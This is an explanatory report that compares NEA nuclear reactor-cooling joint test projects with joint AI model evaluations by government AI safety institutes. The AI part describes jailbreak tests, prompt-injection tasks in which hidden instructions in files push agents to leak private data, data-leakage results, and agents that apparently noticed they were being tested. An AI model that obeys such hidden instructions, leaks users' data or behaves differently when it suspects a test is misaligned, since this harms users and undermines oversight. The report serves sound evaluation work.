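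Simple preparation can remove some of the user effect. After both the PKL-3 and the PKL-4 benchmarks, members recommended allowing more time to prepare the specifications and check volumes, heights, metal masses and starting conditions before anyone runs a calculation. They also wanted the operating agent to identify the key measurements and give each sensor's exact location. The second workshop had to repeat the first one's advice, which suggests that the PKL-4 benchmark had not followed it closely enough.

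Members also recommended combining blind calculations with uncertainty analysis, so that each participant submits a band instead of a single line. A single line will always miss by some amount, and by submitting a band the analyst commits in advance to how large an error is acceptable, so people don't have to argue about it afterwards.

### Workshops and their verdicts

Most of this comparison happens at workshops for the people who run the tests and the people who calculate them. The first was in Barcelona in 2003, followed by others in Pisa, Budapest, Pisa again and Paris. PKL and ATLAS have since held joint workshops in Lucca in 2016 and in Barcelona in 2018 and 2023. The Lucca workshop drew 60 people from 16 countries, and the 2018 workshop drew 55 from 11. The results are confidential, but for the 2023 workshop the members of both projects agreed to share the data in the presentations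 with all participants, according to NEA (2023).

The workshops' general conclusions are more positive than their technical sessions. The reports on the 2016 and 2018 workshops both find, in almost the same sentence, "good performance and satisfactory agreement with experimental results". In 2016 that assessment included the blackout benchmark, in which some participants' calculations had missed an entire heat-up. The session chairs wrote the 2016 summary, and several of them worked for organisations that ran the tests or calculated them. The lists of specific faults are a better guide to the state of the codes, and the authors deserve credit for publishing them.

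Members have also changed their minds about the value of open calculations. In 2016 they agreed unanimously that the benchmarks needed an open phase, but in 2018 they agreed, also unanimously, that the PKL-4 benchmark did not need one. ETHARINUS then had one. An open phase is the only way to find out why a prediction failed, so dropping it saves work but leaves some failures unexplained.

### ISP-52 and the ruptured tubes

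ISP-52 uses the second run of J5.1, a PKL test from ETHARINUS. The test simulates a broken steam line and ruptured tubes in all four steam generators, a combination the NEA considers extremely unlikely. The organisers withheld the results even from ETHARINUS members until the participants had submitted their blind calculations. Simon Schollenberger of Framatome and Alessandro Del Nevo of ENEA, an Italian research agency, lead the exercise, which includes organisations from 14 countries and the European Commission.

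Nearly 30 experts met in Italy in July 2025, according to NEA (2025). ENEA reported on the blind phase. The participants presented their open calculations and discussed how to apply the results to power plants. One stated purpose of the exercise is to help users find the limits of their own methods and reduce the user effect.

*Sapienza Contribution to WGAMA International Standard Problem-52* (Mongiardini, Ciurluini and colleagues, 2025) describes an open calculation by a group at Sapienza University in Rome. The test lasted more than seven and a half hours. Water first flowed from the primary side through the broken tubes into the steam generators. After the team opened a valve to lower the primary pressure, the flow reversed, and the steam generators slowly emptied into the primary side. When they were dry, the core dried out too. The high-pressure pumps started only when the core exit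 temperature passed 350 °C, nearly five hours into the test, and their water cooled the core again.

Heat losses are a problem for everyone who models PKL because they are large relative to the core power. By the group's figures, the vessel, loops, pressuriser and steam generators together lost about 157 kW to the room. That is nearly a fifth of the 880 kW the core produced at the start of the test, and core power was lower later on.

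The group built its model from about 1,200 volumes in RELAP5-3D, a version of RELAP5 that can calculate three-dimensional flow. It found good agreement with the measurements, but the calculated pressure oscillated at about the time the steam generators ran dry and drifted from the measurements after the pumps started. The group suspects that the cause is the code's formula for the maximum flow through an opening, which seems to overestimate how much steam escapes while the core is drying out and to handle cold water badly.

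The group planned to vary heat losses and the heater rods' conductivity, then calculate the first run of J5.1. If the group leaves the model otherwise unchanged, that calculation will show whether the fit to one run carries over to another.

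## The dismantling of PKL and the project that followed

Framatome finished its PKL tests for ETHARINUS in 2024 and then dismantled the facility, 47 years after its first experiment, so nobody can run J5.1 a third time. According to the NEA, that year's work consisted of a pressure-loss test and a simulated small break. The small-break test was meant to establish how switching off the coolant pumps affects peak cladding temperature.

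NEA's *Towards a more integrated approach to safety research in thermal-hydraulic processes*, an account of a project meeting in Erlangen in June 2024, dates the start of PKL's closure to April of that year. The agency gives no date for the last test or the end of the dismantling.

Neither Framatome nor the NEA appears to have published a reason for dismantling PKL. One possible reason is that PKL had lost its German customers, since German power companies had been among the backers of PKL-1 and Germany shut its last three nuclear power stations in April 2023. But reactors of the same make still run abroad, for example at Trillo in Spain, and Framatome has EPRs to support. The German government was also still interested in the research, since LUT University lists it among the partners in the successor project.

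The closure can't have been a complete surprise. NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research Support Facilities for Existing and Advanced Reactors* (2021) named three facilities for research on reactor cooling and containment that were in danger of shutting down in the next few years: PKL, LSTF and the Swiss facility PANDA. The 1997 expert group had already put PKL and PANDA on its list of endangered facilities.

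The dismantling of PKL ended checks on the facility itself as well as new tests. While PKL stood, its team could remeasure a volume that analysts had got wrong in a benchmark, or check where a sensor sat. Now analysts depend on what the team wrote down. The 2021 review made recommendations about preserving experimental data, a subject that earlier reviews had not treated separately. According to NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research Joint Projects*, the agency asks partners to plan from the start of a project how they will keep its results.

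### Fifteen experiments from a closed facility

At the Barcelona workshop in November 2023, members began to discuss what should follow ETHARINUS. By June 2024 they were considering SYSTHER (short for "system thermal-hydraulics"), which was to start in early 2025. The first meetings did not take place until October 2025. CSN (2026) lists Spain's participation from 2025 to 2028, so the planned end seems not to have moved.

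The table shows the proposal as the NEA described it.

| Operating agent | Facility | Subject | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framatome | PKL | whole cooling system | 15, already carried out |
| LUT University | PWR PACTEL and MOTEL | whole cooling system | 5 in total, including those at PASI |
| LUT University | PASI | passive heat removal | see above |
| CEA | MISTRA | containment | 6 |

So 15 of the 26 experiments, or 58 per cent, had finished before the project began. The NEA nevertheless referred to "five advanced experimental facilities" when it announced the first meetings. It would be more accurate to say four facilities and an archive.

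When members buy finished experiments, they know that the tests worked and don't have to wait for them. The measurements can still be used for blind calculations if Framatome withholds them from the participants, as the organisers of ISP-52 did with a run from ETHARINUS.

Members give up their influence over the tests. The experiments are already over, so nobody can change the size of a break or ask for an extra thermocouple. Framatome also knew how the 15 experiments had turned out when it offered them, so it could have left out tests that made its reactors look bad. Nothing suggests that it did, but outsiders would need a list of all the unpublished PKL tests to check. The NEA doesn't explain when Framatome ran the 15 experiments or who paid for them at the time.

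Members will have some say over the new tests. The proposal discussed in June 2024 had three focus areas: how changing the conditions affects the behaviour of the water and steam, passive heat removal, and how systems interact in complex accidents. By October 2025 the project had added a fourth, "open test options for innovative solutions". This fourth area resembles the open subject in the ROSA programme, although only the Finnish and French facilities can provide the tests.

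### What SYSTHER costs and who is in it

LUT University gives the total budget as about €5 million, including €1.2 million for its own part. LUT's part works out to €240,000 for each of its five proposed tests, about half of what a test cost in the earlier projects. Some of that money may come from Finland, since the economics ministry and the funding agency Business Finland are partners.

The price of the PKL data isn't public. If each of CEA's six tests cost as much as one of LUT's, the six would take €1.4 million, leaving about €2.4 million for the PKL experiments and shared expenses such as the NEA's fee. Members would then be paying at most about €157,000 per finished experiment. This is a rough guess, because tests in a containment vessel may cost much more or less than tests in a cooling system. If it is roughly right, the data were fairly cheap but still took up a large part of a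 budget that might have paid for new tests.

The membership is unclear. The NEA counted 14 countries at the first meetings, while LUT University's list of partners covers only nine: Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Belgium, China, Czechia and the United States, which all belonged to ETHARINUS, are missing from the list. The university's list may be incomplete, or some countries may have sent people to the meetings without joining.

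Even so, the list has more than 50 organisations, including eleven Japanese power companies and three Japanese reactor manufacturers. Another partner is Steady Energy, a Finnish company that wants to build small reactors for district heating. Its presence fits the project's emphasis on passive systems and small modular reactors, neither of which PKL's designers had in mind.

The project had published no measurements by mid-2026. NEA's *SYSTHER Joint Project advances experimental and analytical activities* describes the second round of meetings, which LUT University hosted in Lappeenranta from 16 to 18 June. Partners reviewed recent results and the specifications for tests at all five facilities, including PKL, and discussed how to apply measurements from small facilities to a full-size reactor. The NEA gave no figures or final list of tests, so the numbers in the proposal remain the best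 guide to the programme.

### The Russian tests

ETHARINUS had been meant to use a third facility besides PKL and PACTEL. An earlier version of the NEA's project page included PSB-VVER in Elektrogorsk, Russia, and counted Russia among 14 participating countries, with the word "suspended" in brackets. In the final version the Russian facility is gone and there are 13 countries. (Both versions give the number of participating organisations as 24, so either somebody joined late or one of the counts is wrong.)

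NEA's *PSB-VVER Project* describes the facility as a large scaled-down model of the VVER-1000, a Russian pressurised water reactor. Tests there would have been directly useful to Czechia, an ETHARINUS member that runs two of these reactors at Temelín.

The obvious explanation is the war in Ukraine. Interfax's *Russia's membership in OECD Nuclear Energy Agency suspended* (2022) quotes an NEA statement that the OECD's ruling body suspended Russia on 11 April 2022, effective 11 May. About eight weeks into the invasion, the NEA's steering committee condemned Russian attacks on Ukraine's nuclear infrastructure and the occupation of the Zaporizhzhia power station. The station's six reactors are VVER-1000s, the type that PSB-VVER models.

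The timing fits, but the NEA has not published an explanation for dropping the tests. ETHARINUS began in October 2020, about a year and a half before the suspension, so the Russian centre could have run some tests in that time, but it is not known whether it did.

Russia's loss of membership also doesn't explain everything by itself. The NEA ran a joint project at PSB-VVER from 2003 to 2008, before Russia joined the agency in 2013. China has never been a member and took part in ETHARINUS to the end. A country outside the NEA can therefore join a project, and even host one, if the other members want it there. After February 2022 most of them presumably didn't want Russia, and sanctions may have made it difficult to pay a Russian institute.

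The German facility's owner gave it up. The Russian facility may work perfectly, but it doesn't help members who can't or won't use it.

### LSTF without a joint project

Japan stopped hosting joint projects after ROSA-2, but JAEA kept using LSTF for national and bilateral work. The facility was 40 years old when participants in an NEA workshop toured it in December 2025. The NEA doesn't report how many experiments JAEA has run there since ROSA-2, so LSTF may be much less busy than it was.

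The other projects have continued to use its results. According to the Consejo de Seguridad Nuclear, KAERI's first ideas for ATLAS-4 included repeating an LSTF test on natural circulation. So a former host can contribute for years through old measurements if it keeps them in order. It is better if the original facility is still standing, because its team can rerun the test if the repeat gives a different result.

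According to the NEA, keeping LSTF usable requires preventive maintenance, skilled technical support, modifications for new kinds of test, better instruments and money for the experts who run it. Most of these costs continue even when no one has ordered a test.

### What a joint project can do for a facility

ETHARINUS had a budget of €4.9 million for four years, or about €1.2 million a year. If an engineer or technician costs an employer €120,000 to €150,000 a year, which is a reasonable assumption, that would pay for eight to ten people and leave nothing for parts, electricity or the building. Some of the budget may also have gone to the tests in Finland. If the host country paid half the project's cost, as is usual, the foreign members may have contributed only about €600,000 a year.

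PKL's running costs don't seem to be public, so nobody outside Framatome can work out what share of them the projects covered. The NEA's 2021 review offers a rough comparison. Its experts gave particular weight to facilities that would cost more than €5 million to replace, which is about the budget of a whole phase. Replacing PKL would probably cost several times that. A phase's budget could therefore pay for tests at a facility that somebody else had built and was willing to maintain, but not for a new PKL.

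The experts expected the larger facilities to need more international cooperation to survive, and they urged the CSNI to support joint projects at the three endangered ones. PKL already had a joint project when the review came out but still closed. LSTF had gone years without one but still existed in 2025. PANDA had a project with a mandate until 2025. Three cases are few, but they show that a joint project doesn't guarantee a facility's survival and that a facility can survive without one.

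The NEA credits joint projects with helping to preserve essential facilities, and PKL, which was in danger in 2001 but stayed busy until 2024, looks like a very good example. The projects probably did help, since a manager who wants to keep an expensive test hall has a much stronger case with a four-year contract. But LSTF's history since 2021 shows that a facility on a danger list doesn't always close, and Framatome had its own reasons to keep PKL, which it used to study conditions in the EPR. Nobody knows how many of PKL's last 23 years were due to the projects.

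The decision to close PKL remained with its owner, Framatome, whatever the projects contributed. There is no public sign that the members of ETHARINUS offered more money to keep PKL open, or that Framatome asked them to. State institutes such as JAEA and KAERI may be steadier hosts than a company, because research is their purpose and they don't have to justify a test hall by its sales. But they depend on their governments' support, which Italy's SPES had lacked.

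SYSTHER spreads its tests over more hosts, so losing one would harm it less. For accidents in the whole cooling system, though, it still relies on a single laboratory, LUT University in Lappeenranta, because MISTRA models only a containment and PKL has been dismantled. The NEA already described LUT in 2024 as one of the few laboratories left in Europe that could do such work. SYSTHER and ATLAS-4 are both due to end in 2028, and neither can have a successor unless a host offers one.

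## Joint tests of AI models by government institutes

Joint government testing of AI models began in 2024, much later than the nuclear projects, when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was founded. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most are represented by an AI safety institute, a public body that evaluates AI models. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the members changed the network's mandate at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

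The network has published three joint exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for a fourth and had found none by October 2026. (In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, not a comparison of calculations as in the nuclear projects.)

| | Pilot | Language exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
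| Leads | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) | Singapore (leaks and fraud), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) |
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in the language tests | two unnamed models in each part |
| Tasks | three public benchmarks | up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language; 119 cybersecurity tasks |
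| Languages | 14, in one benchmark | 10 | 9, for leaks and fraud |
| Runs | not given | one per language and model | one per language and model; ten per cybersecurity task |

### Three teams, one model, different scores

For the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone can download and run. They chose easy benchmarks because they wanted to learn how to test together and had little interest in the scores. One was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which models already scored close to the maximum.

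According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams still measured different scores on GSM8K: 96.4 per cent for the American team, 94.8 for the British and 89.9 for the Singaporean. After exchanging code and output logs and reading the transcripts together, they traced the differences to their limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to how their programs extracted its final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

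This is the user effect that nuclear engineers know from their codes, but here the teams could find the cause within weeks because they had access to all the material. They looked for it only because the scores disagreed. If all three programs had misread the same answers, the scores would have matched and nobody would have read the transcripts.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the United Kingdom's. No team made a mistake, but the Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent time improving their instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. Which score is right depends on its purpose. A government worried about what a model could do for a skilled user should look at the highest. The network suggested reporting results for a range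 of set-ups and registering the method before the test.

Only the American team ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The team's worked examples were in English, which may explain some of the gap.

### Ten languages and a machine as grader

The language exercise tested whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules.

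Another model, the judge, graded every answer. People at the institutes then graded the answers in their own languages, and their grade overrode the judge's when the two disagreed. On average they found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The report does not identify which model got which score. Answers in other languages were mostly somewhat worse than those in English. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, with only about half the answers acceptable for at least one model in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, the answers in English were worse than those in the other languages.

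The judge's ratings differed from the human graders' in more than 5 per cent of cases in six of the ten languages, and the rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 per cent. In the most common type of disagreement, the model opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted the response because of the warning.

Translation caused a different kind of error. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in a work by T. S. Eliot, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would not have been an infringement there.

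Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems. The main results still come from one run per language, although Singapore had first repeated the English test three times and the Japanese test twice and found the results consistent enough.

### Agents with access to tools

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps and can use tools, for example to read files or send e-mails. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's test of agents, its largest so far. Nine members took part. The United States did not, but its institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had written software used in the cybersecurity tests.

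Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. (The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also names Japan as a lead, but the full report does not.) Most of the tasks came from seven public benchmarks. Some had been written for chatbots, so the team reworded questions as instructions, changing "how can I do this" to "do this for me". Kenya wrote ten new tasks on phishing and other fraud. All the tools were imitations, so that no real money would move if an agent sent stolen funds.

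There were three kinds of task:

- The user asks for something harmful, and the agent should refuse.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a hidden instruction, for instance to send private data to a stranger. The agent should do the task and ignore the instruction.
- The user asks for something harmless but vague or risky, such as posting a list of messages, one of which contains a password. The agent should leave the password out or ask.

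The institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools into eight languages, and Singapore ran two models on them. Model A, the larger, passed 33 to 57 per cent of tasks depending on the language, with a mean of 46. Model B passed 14 to 35 per cent, with a mean of 23. The highest pass rate, 57 per cent, was lower than the result for the worst category in the language exercise, though the models and tasks were different.

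The failure rate of more than half overstates how often the agents behaved dangerously, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't get a tool to work. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks failed in execution. The results can also understate the risk. Hidden instructions succeeded less often in Farsi than in English, but Canada's institute examined the transcripts and found that the models were worse at using the tools they needed to obey them. The institute expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

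A single pass rate is therefore not very informative, as France's institute pointed out. In Hindi, for example, Model B passed 31 per cent of the tasks with harmful requests but only 11 per cent of those with hidden instructions, whereas Model A did better on hidden instructions. Small differences in this test are not meaningful, since 2 percentage points correspond to about three tasks and each model ran each task only once per language.

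Some agents also appeared to notice that the situation was artificial. One agent was asked to invent an identity and apply for a social security number. It did so and added a remark about using such simulations responsibly. The English tests had at least two such cases for Model A and five for Model B. The transcripts do not show whether these agents would have refused real requests.

### How far to trust the judges

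The agent exercise used two judges. Singapore kept their verdicts off the main grading sheet to avoid influencing the human graders, a change participants had asked for after the language exercise. One judge disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

These figures are worse than they look. The human graders passed roughly 35 per cent of all tasks, so a judge that always answered "fail" would have disagreed with them on about 35 per cent of tasks. In the hardest languages, the actual judges were hardly more useful than that. The comparison is approximate because the report's disagreement rate excludes tasks that nobody could assess.

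The judges were usually too lenient. In one task, they treated an order to move money out of stolen accounts as a harmless request. In other tasks, an agent began something harmful and then stopped to ask a question. The human graders counted this as partial compliance and failed it, but a judge sometimes let it pass. For Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the humans. The humans also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

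France's institute thought the instructions to the judges were partly at fault. The instructions required the judge to identify the type of task, although the testers already knew it. The institute wrote a version without that step and tried it on another model.

Korea's institute varied the models instead. It ran Model A five times at each of eleven temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant difference in safety. It also compared smaller and larger versions of other models. The larger ones usually passed more often, but one did worse on fraud than the smaller version. The institute could not say whether the judges had mislabelled the larger model's answers or that model had carried out more of the harmful tasks. These results depend on the judges' scoring, which the rest of the exercise had found inadequate.

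### What changed with the settings

The British-led part of the exercise tested whether agents could break into computer systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), three members ran these tests: the Commission's AI Office, the United Kingdom and Australia. They tested two openly available models, here called E and F, on two benchmarks of puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and the easier Intercode has 79. With ten attempts per task, a full set for both models came to 2,380 attempts.

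The three institutes first ran the same basic set-up, then changed one setting at a time. A token in the table is a piece of text, often a short word.

| Setting changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Temperature raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39%; Model F was much less sensitive |
| Token limit raised from 2.5 to 5 million | almost no additional tasks solved (Model F not tried on Cybench) |
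| More attempts per task | the result became more certain up to five attempts, then hardly at all |
| Prompt asking for more explicit reasoning | scores on Intercode fell from 67.5% to about 62% for Model E, and from 56.5% to between 51% and 56% for Model F |
| Python or Bash tool removed | scores fell slightly; agents used far more tokens |

The United Kingdom's institute combined these results in a statistical model that estimates the effect of each setting, accounting for differences in task difficulty. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. Temperature had a clear effect on Model E. The changes to prompts and tools had no significant effect, so the drops in the last two rows may be due to chance.

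The tool result is weak evidence of robustness for another reason. When the testers removed the agent's direct access to Python, they left Python installed, so the agent could still start it from Bash. In the same way, it could start Bash from Python when they removed direct access to Bash. A harder test would have removed the program itself.

The report contradicts itself on temperature. Its detailed results all show Model E getting worse, but its key findings list Model F instead. Somebody probably swapped the letters. Either way, testers should try a few settings on each model before the full test.

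The transcripts explain some of the scores. Model E used up its tokens in 81 per cent of its failures on Cybench. Doubling the token limit barely helped, because the agent repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next in 55 per cent of its attempts. Model F rarely did this, but it gave up in about 40 per cent of its failures.

Some failures were the testers' fault. In one Intercode task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this error alone made four of ten attempts fail. In another, the agent needed a file from the internet that the test computer couldn't reach, and both models failed every time. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40 per cent of Model F's failures and 13 per cent of Model E's. Not every problem made the task impossible, but the scores are probably too low, and by different amounts for the two models,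 which makes the comparison between them less certain.

All these scores are now out of date. The advice about tokens is the most likely to have become outdated too, and Seah and colleagues warn that a more capable model might make good use of a larger token budget. If so, a token limit based on the 2025 results would make that model look less dangerous than it is.

### The same scenarios in two set-ups

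Pairs of institutes have also tested models without the rest of the network. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before each was released. In 2026, the Singaporean and Korean institutes ran something closer to a counterpart test, on three models that were already available.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test in which two institutes each designed six office tasks and both ran all twelve, each with its own software. In one task, the agent arranges a meeting with another company and sends everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that meeting mention that the agent's employer is thinking of suing the other company. The agent has to remind its colleagues of this without revealing it to the guests.

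None of the tasks involved an attacker. Each had between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria, some for doing the task correctly and some for handling the data safely. If the agent never sent the e-mail, the judge marked the question about its contents as not applicable. The two institutes thus avoided a problem with the 2025 exercise, in which an agent could appear safe because it was incompetent.

The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent met every criterion, with up to 60 runs behind each figure.

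| Tasks designed by | Model | Run by Singapore | Run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7 | 15.0 |
| Singapore | B | 58.3 | 35.0 |
| Singapore | C | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Korea | A | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| Korea | B | 36.4 | 31.7 |
| Korea | C | 19.2 | 18.3 |

(These models are not the A, B and C of the 2025 exercise.)

Both institutes ranked the three models in the same order on both sets of tasks, and their scores differ by less than 5 points in five of the six comparisons. On the Korean tasks, Singapore left out 17 runs that had hit its step limit. Counting those runs as failures brings the two institutes' scores for each model on these tasks within 2 points of each other.

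The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks, where the gap was 23 points, nearly all of it from correctness. Model B's data handling was fully safe in 60 of 60 runs in Singapore and 59 of 60 in Korea, but its work was fully correct in 35 runs in Singapore and 21 in Korea. The institutes had simulated the user differently and connected the agent to different versions of the tools, and either difference could have caused the gap. Tests with a single set-up would not have revealed how much the result could vary.

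The agreement between the two institutes' results is limited evidence that they are accurate, because both institutes used the same model as the judge and as the simulated user. An error in the model's judgement would affect both sets of results, much as any error from using electric heaters would affect both PKL and LSTF.

The 2026 agents met between 74 and 94 per cent of the correctness criteria. The tasks differ too much from those of 2025 to measure progress, but the agents failed in a different way. They usually got far enough to obtain information they could leak, and often leaked it while completing the task.

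### Who writes the tests, who runs them and who sees the transcripts

Adan and colleagues used the network's reports to record what each institute did in the three exercises. The table shows the number of exercises in which each institute had each role.

| Institute | Led | Led or designed new parts | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
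| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the language exercise and the Singaporean part of the agent exercise, the members discussed what should count as harmful. But Singapore ran the main tests, wrote the guide for the human graders and led the analysis. The other institutes mostly translated the tasks, graded the answers in their languages and wrote a chapter on each language.

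Adan and colleagues see this as a problem of control. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran and scored them with its own instruments, and the reports don't give Kenya the means to repeat the test. The judges were also least reliable in languages whose speakers had little say over the scoring, and no Indian institute took part in the Telugu or Hindi tests.

The criticism is a fair description, but the reports can't show whether Kenya wanted a larger role. Canada, a rich country, had much the same role. The reports may also describe the leads' work in more detail than everyone else's, and the pilot report names only its three leads.

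No budget for the exercises seems to be public. The agent report lists 70 contributors, all from the participating institutes, so each member probably paid its own people. If so, the exercises would be cheap to start because they need no common fund, and a member could easily leave because it would lose no fee.

Institutes in the network had broad access to the raw test records. Singapore sent each institute the agents' full records in the languages that institute was grading, including every tool call and the reasoning before it. In the cybersecurity part, Kenya, Canada and Korea analysed transcripts of tests they had not run.

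Outsiders get less information. The network put the prompts of the language exercise online, and its reports came out far sooner than those of the nuclear projects. But the report on the language exercise doesn't identify which model earned which score, and the report on agents doesn't identify the models or the judges. An outsider who wanted to repeat the agent test therefore couldn't be sure of using the same model. Readers of a PKL report may have to wait years for the measurements, but they know which facility produced them.

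The members have been debating how much to disclose. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a paper in which Canada's institute argues for disclosing as much as possible about methods, except details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards.

According to the same account, the network completed its first guide to best practice at its 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guide is for independent evaluators and covers, among other things, how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, bring out a model's full ability and keep logs. Most of these topics correspond to a problem in one of the three exercises. The members intend to agree on further guidance, particularly for agents.

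## How far the arrangement could carry over to AI evaluation

The AI institutes have now completed three joint exercises and produced a guide to best practice. Their reports describe nothing like a nuclear joint project, with its multi-year contract, common fund and agreed list of tests. Whether the institutes should want one depends on which features of the nuclear projects were useful and whether those features would still work for testing AI models.

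### What PKL, ROSA and ATLAS had in common

| | PKL | ROSA | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | reactor vendor | state research institute | state research institute |
| Changes by members | added subjects, kept a reserve list | merged four requests into three tests | postponed or replaced some tests |
| Open places | one subject in PKL-4 | one of six subjects in the first project | 2 of 8 tests in the first project, 2 of 10 planned in the third |
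| Repeats | one test shared with LSTF in PKL-2 | supplied most of the accidents that others repeated | four accidents from LSTF in two projects |
| Predictions | blind benchmarks among members | the host's own advance calculations | blind benchmarks among members |
| Host's interest | evidence for its reactors | users for an expensive facility | evidence for Korean passive systems |

In all three, the host made the first offer and the members changed part of it. Open places made up a fifth to a quarter of the tests in those two ATLAS projects, but this overstates how much the members chose, because KAERI had already suggested filling the open topic of its first project with repeats of tests from other facilities. OECD/NEA (2021), by contrast, describes ROSA's open tests as "defined by participants". One of these ROSA tests showed that the core exit thermocouples respond late. A single success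 doesn't prove that open places produce better tests, but they are little burden on the host.

The hosts differed most in what they had to gain. Framatome sold reactors of the kind it was testing, KAERI wanted evidence for Korean designs, and JAEA seems mainly to have needed partners for LSTF. Members had much the same protection in all three projects. They received the measurements and could calculate the accident with their own codes, so even a country without a facility could contradict the host. Giving members the data to check the host's conclusions is probably the feature most worth copying in AI evaluation.

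### Proposals for shared AI testing, and a sceptical view

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes building on the network of institutes to create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The institutes would first test models together and learn where they need common methods. If they then wrote the same methods into their national rules, this would create an international standard.

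The proposal's practical argument for joint testing is that developers won't want to give every institute a different kind of access, supply the same information repeatedly, or wait through rounds of tests that yield the same evidence. One joint test could replace several national ones.

The NEA projects are a more modest model than the IAEA, since their members fund tests together and do not carry out inspections. They also need no treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional AI safety treaty, which might achieve much more but would be far harder to conclude than a contract between institutes.

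Developers could also share tests among themselves. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests that they pool computing power for safety tests, which would speed up testing and help smaller companies. It cites a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal evaluations on the other's public models. This provided a useful second opinion, but the two competitors decided what to test and publish, and no regulator had a vote.

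*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), the main sceptical assessment, compares four areas and concludes that rival states would find it harder to share infrastructure and evaluations than to work together on protocols or ways to verify an agreement. It also points out that the software for the network's pilot, Inspect and Moonshot, came from individual members rather than from cooperation.

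The point about software is a weak objection, because PKL, LSTF and ATLAS also began as national facilities and other countries joined later. But to find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, testers have to work out how to get that help from it, and a rival could use what they learn. The nuclear projects never had this difficulty, because knowing how steam clears a loop seal doesn't help anyone make a weapon. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) tentatively proposes what these two institutes should pass on to the rest of the network.

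### What the nuclear features would mean for AI

A nuclear host owned a facility that nobody else could quickly replace. AI institutes can rent computers, so hardly any of them need a host for simple question-and-answer tests. The scarce resources are a secure place to test agents that can attack computers, a laboratory with biologists, staff who know how to bring out a model's full ability, and the trust of developers. One institute seldom has all of these, so it would make sense to have different hosts for different subjects.

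Members would need more influence than most have had so far. In the 29 cases that Adan and colleagues recorded, an institute led only eight times and ran models thirteen times. That alone need not be unfair, since only the operating agents ran the tests in the nuclear projects, but the other members could check them with their own codes. The equivalent in AI evaluation would be to give every member the transcripts, the scoring software and the right to rescore the runs by its own criteria. If the test programme also had an open place, a member such as Kenya could ask for a whole test of fraud instead of contributing tasks to another member's test.

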